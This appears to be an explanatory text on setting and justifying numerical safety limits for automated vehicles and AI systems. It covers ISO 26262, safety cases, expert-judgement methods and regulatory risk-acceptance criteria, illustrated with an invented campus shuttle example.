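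Another problem concerns redundancy. Under ISO 26262, engineers may lower the level for each of two independent parts only if each part can meet the whole safety requirement alone. A camera or radar that sometimes misses a pedestrian cannot do that, so each sensor channel must keep the original level, even if the two together are much more reliable than either one.

Werling and colleagues propose that a revised standard should link ASILs to failure rates, as IEC 61508 does for its integrity levels, and let users choose the acceptance criterion separately. The requirements for sensors and software would then come from the same budget. But the link would not show that a program developed to a given level achieves the corresponding rate.

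Salem and colleagues draw a related distinction between how much a safety measure reduces risk and how reliably it works. In their analysis, IEC 61508 treats the two separately, while ISO 26262 merges them. An ASIL might indicate how carefully developers built the campus shuttle's radar emergency brake, but the team also needs to know whether the brake, when it works, prevents nine collisions in ten or only two.

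### One argument for numbers and judgements

Engineers need a way to present these different kinds of evidence together. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Krook and colleagues draw theirs as a diagram in which each claim rests on more detailed claims, until every branch ends in evidence. A simplified safety case for the city shuttle might look like this:

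| Claim (invented) | Evidence | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| The camera layer fails on fewer than one conflict in 1,000 | 3,000 representative conflicts without a failure | Measured rate |
| The brake relay fails less than twice in a million hours | Records of similar relays | Measured rate |
| The software contains few dangerous errors | Code reviews and tests for ASIL D | Level of rigour |
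| The three layers rarely fail together | Separate computers, tests with one computer disabled, expert review | Test and judgement |
| The team has found the important hazards | STPA, road tests and incident reports | Judgement |

The table shows which claims lack a measured rate. A reviewer who doubts the fourth claim can also see that the limit of one miss in 10 million depends on it. The format does not make weak evidence stronger, and a team could write a persuasive argument around a number it has guessed.

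Krook and colleagues use formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about models of a system, to strengthen the step in which engineers divide a safety requirement among a vehicle's parts. They prove that if the sensors, the planning software and the brakes all behave as specified, the vehicle does not hit a pedestrian. Each specification then gets a probability of being violated, and these probabilities together must not exceed the vehicle's limit. The proof ensures that the division leaves no gap, but engineers must still measure how often the detector violates its specification.

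Expert judgement can enter such a calculation as a range. In a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, each expert gives ranges for the unknown quantities and also for test questions whose answers the organisers already know. If an expert's 90 per cent ranges contain the right answer only half the time, that expert is overconfident and gets less weight.

Suppose the experts' combined 90 per cent range for the campus detector runs from one miss in 100,000 to one in 1,000, with a middle value of one in 10,000. If their uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average miss rate is higher, about one in 3,800, because the worst cases contribute most to it. The first design needs a miss rate below one in 50,000 to meet the limit of one death in 100 million hours. Given the experts' range, the chance of that is about one in eight. With the lower speed and the emergency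 brake, a miss rate of one in 1,000 is enough, and the probability of meeting the limit rises to 95 per cent.

One objection is that the 95 per cent figure looks more precise than it is, and a reader who sees it alone may believe it was measured. It comes from the experts' opinions, and it treats the benefits of the lower speed and the emergency brake as known. If the experts' range should be twice as wide on the logarithmic scale, the figure drops to about 79 per cent.

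The calculation is still useful for comparing the designs. Anyone who accepts the assumed benefits should prefer the second design, whichever range they choose. The team can also change one input at a time to find out which assumption matters most, a method called sensitivity analysis in the BMW framework. In one example, the risk from the partly blocked lane depended mainly on the car's speed, and more accurate brake control would hardly reduce it. The engineers therefore limited how much faster the car could go than the traffic in the next lane.

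Werling and colleagues claim that even approximate calculations often lead to more consistent decisions than purely qualitative assessments, but they cite no experiment that compares the two. They report that their risk estimates sometimes rose when data replaced an early assumption, which is a good reason to label assumptions clearly and to distrust early results.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for general AI

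For decades, nuclear engineers have combined failure rates and expert estimates in a method called probabilistic risk assessment. They work out which sequences of failures could release radiation, estimate the frequency of each sequence and add the frequencies. In 2025, Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues proposed adapting this method to general-purpose AI systems, which lack a long record of failures.

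In their proposal, assessors start with aspects of the system, such as its capabilities and what it has access to, and trace how these could lead to harm in society. They assign each path a likelihood band and a severity band, and record their evidence and assumptions. A tool then combines the results in a report card. The method keeps ranked levels but requires written reasoning behind each one.

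Assessors can add such levels only if each band has numerical limits, as with the entries in a hazard log. They still have to judge which band a new kind of harm belongs in and avoid counting the same cause several times. A campus operator can at least count conflicts with pedestrians, but the developer of a general AI system may not know what users will ask it to do.

### Where the limit comes from

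The most common criterion for automated driving is a positive risk balance, which requires a vehicle to cause fewer injuries and deaths than human drivers. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) contrasts this with the principle, known by its French abbreviation GAMAB, that a new system must be at least as good as existing ones. A shuttle that replaced a bus might therefore have to be as safe as the bus, which could be a stricter test than being as safe as the average car.

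Werling and colleagues require an automated system's injury rate at each severity level to be below the human rate by a safety factor. In their example, human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours. With a safety factor of two, the automated system would have to cause fewer than 75. They count only crashes that the system causes, leaving out those that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent. The human figure must leave out the same kind of crash, or the comparison will be biased towards the automated system.

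Another criterion starts from the lowest natural death rate of any age group, about two deaths per 10,000 people a year, and allows a technology to add no more than a twentieth of that. For a person who spends 400 hours a year in a vehicle, Werling and colleagues calculate a limit of one death in 40 million hours. They find that the hidden criterion in ISO 26262 sets a similar limit.

Nuclear regulation in the United States has explicit numerical goals, while regulators of automated vehicles have mostly stated theirs in words. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) traces how the US nuclear regulator has used "quantitative health objectives" in licensing. One objective is that a reactor should add no more than 0.1 per cent to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident.

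| Rules | Test of acceptable risk | Number |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, for cars whose driver must be ready to take over | No more risk than with a competent and careful human driver | None for the overall risk |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, for fully automated vehicles | The same comparison; the manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria | Indicative: one death in 10 million hours |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | At least as safe as careful and competent human drivers | None |

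The EU's figure appears in a note to the regulation as adopted in 2022. It is based on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars, and manufacturers may use other measures if they can justify them. The city shuttle's invented limit of two deaths in 100 million hours is five times stricter. The EU figure is a rate per hour, so the number of deaths it allows per kilometre depends on speed. A vehicle that averages 40 kilometres per hour is allowed one death in 400 million kilometres, while one that averages 15 is allowed one in 150 million. Ten shuttles would need about 1,000 years without a death to show compliance from their own record.

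Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* that neither the UN regulation nor the EU one defines "risk" or "safety". Both specify only that a risk is unreasonable when it is "increased compared to a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle", so engineers have to infer what the two terms mean. The comparison is also hard to make because nobody records how many miles careful drivers cover, so even Waymo's record cannot show whether its vehicles meet this standard.

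The UK's test has the same difficulty. In 2025 the government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, after setting out safety principles that explain the standard in more detail. The UN has drafted a broader regulation for automated driving, which relies on a safety case and an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety.

Aviation already has numerical objectives for failures, but how a learned component can support them is an open question. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's proposals centre on "learning assurance", which means controlling how data is collected, documenting training and testing how well the model handles new inputs. This extends the idea of a level of rigour to machine learning. A developer would still need a method like Pai's to connect the test results to a failure probability.

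### May anyone state a number of deaths in advance?

A manufacturer that accepts one death in 10 million hours has put in writing that it expects its product to kill people. Some people object to this on principle, and a company's lawyers may object for other reasons. The word "safety" can encourage the objection on principle. Nolte and colleagues note that engineers understand it as the absence of unacceptable risk, while dictionaries define it as the absence of danger. They also cite German legal writing that comes close to the dictionary definition.

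They reply that an absolute standard would rule out automated vehicles altogether, because developers cannot foresee every situation on an open road. A campus shuttle that stopped whenever a pedestrian was in sight would injure almost nobody, but it would also carry very few passengers. Every regulator that allows a vehicle on the road accepts some risk. ISO 26262 also has a criterion, but engineers had to work out its value from the tables. Stating the number at least lets people outside the industry challenge it.

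A total number of deaths does not show who bears the risk. Suppose the campus shuttle replaces cars and halves the number of pedestrians killed, but is more dangerous for wheelchair users than the cars were. It would have a positive risk balance, but wheelchair users would have good reason to reject it. Nolte and colleagues discuss work by Phil Koopman and William Widen, who argue that safety should cover more than net harm. Driving past stopped school buses, as Waymo's cars did, is an example of a safety problem that a measure of net harm can miss. The team could add limits that a good average cannot offset, such as a maximum miss rate for wheelchair users and a ban on passing a stopped school bus.

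Engineers cannot calculate how strict any of these limits should be. Warg and colleagues deliberately leave out a figure and describe the acceptable level as partly a political question. Surveys can help, but they do not produce agreement. One crash rate that He and colleagues mention would be acceptable to only half of the people surveyed. Pedestrians on the city route would also have less choice than the shuttle's passengers, who can decide not to board.
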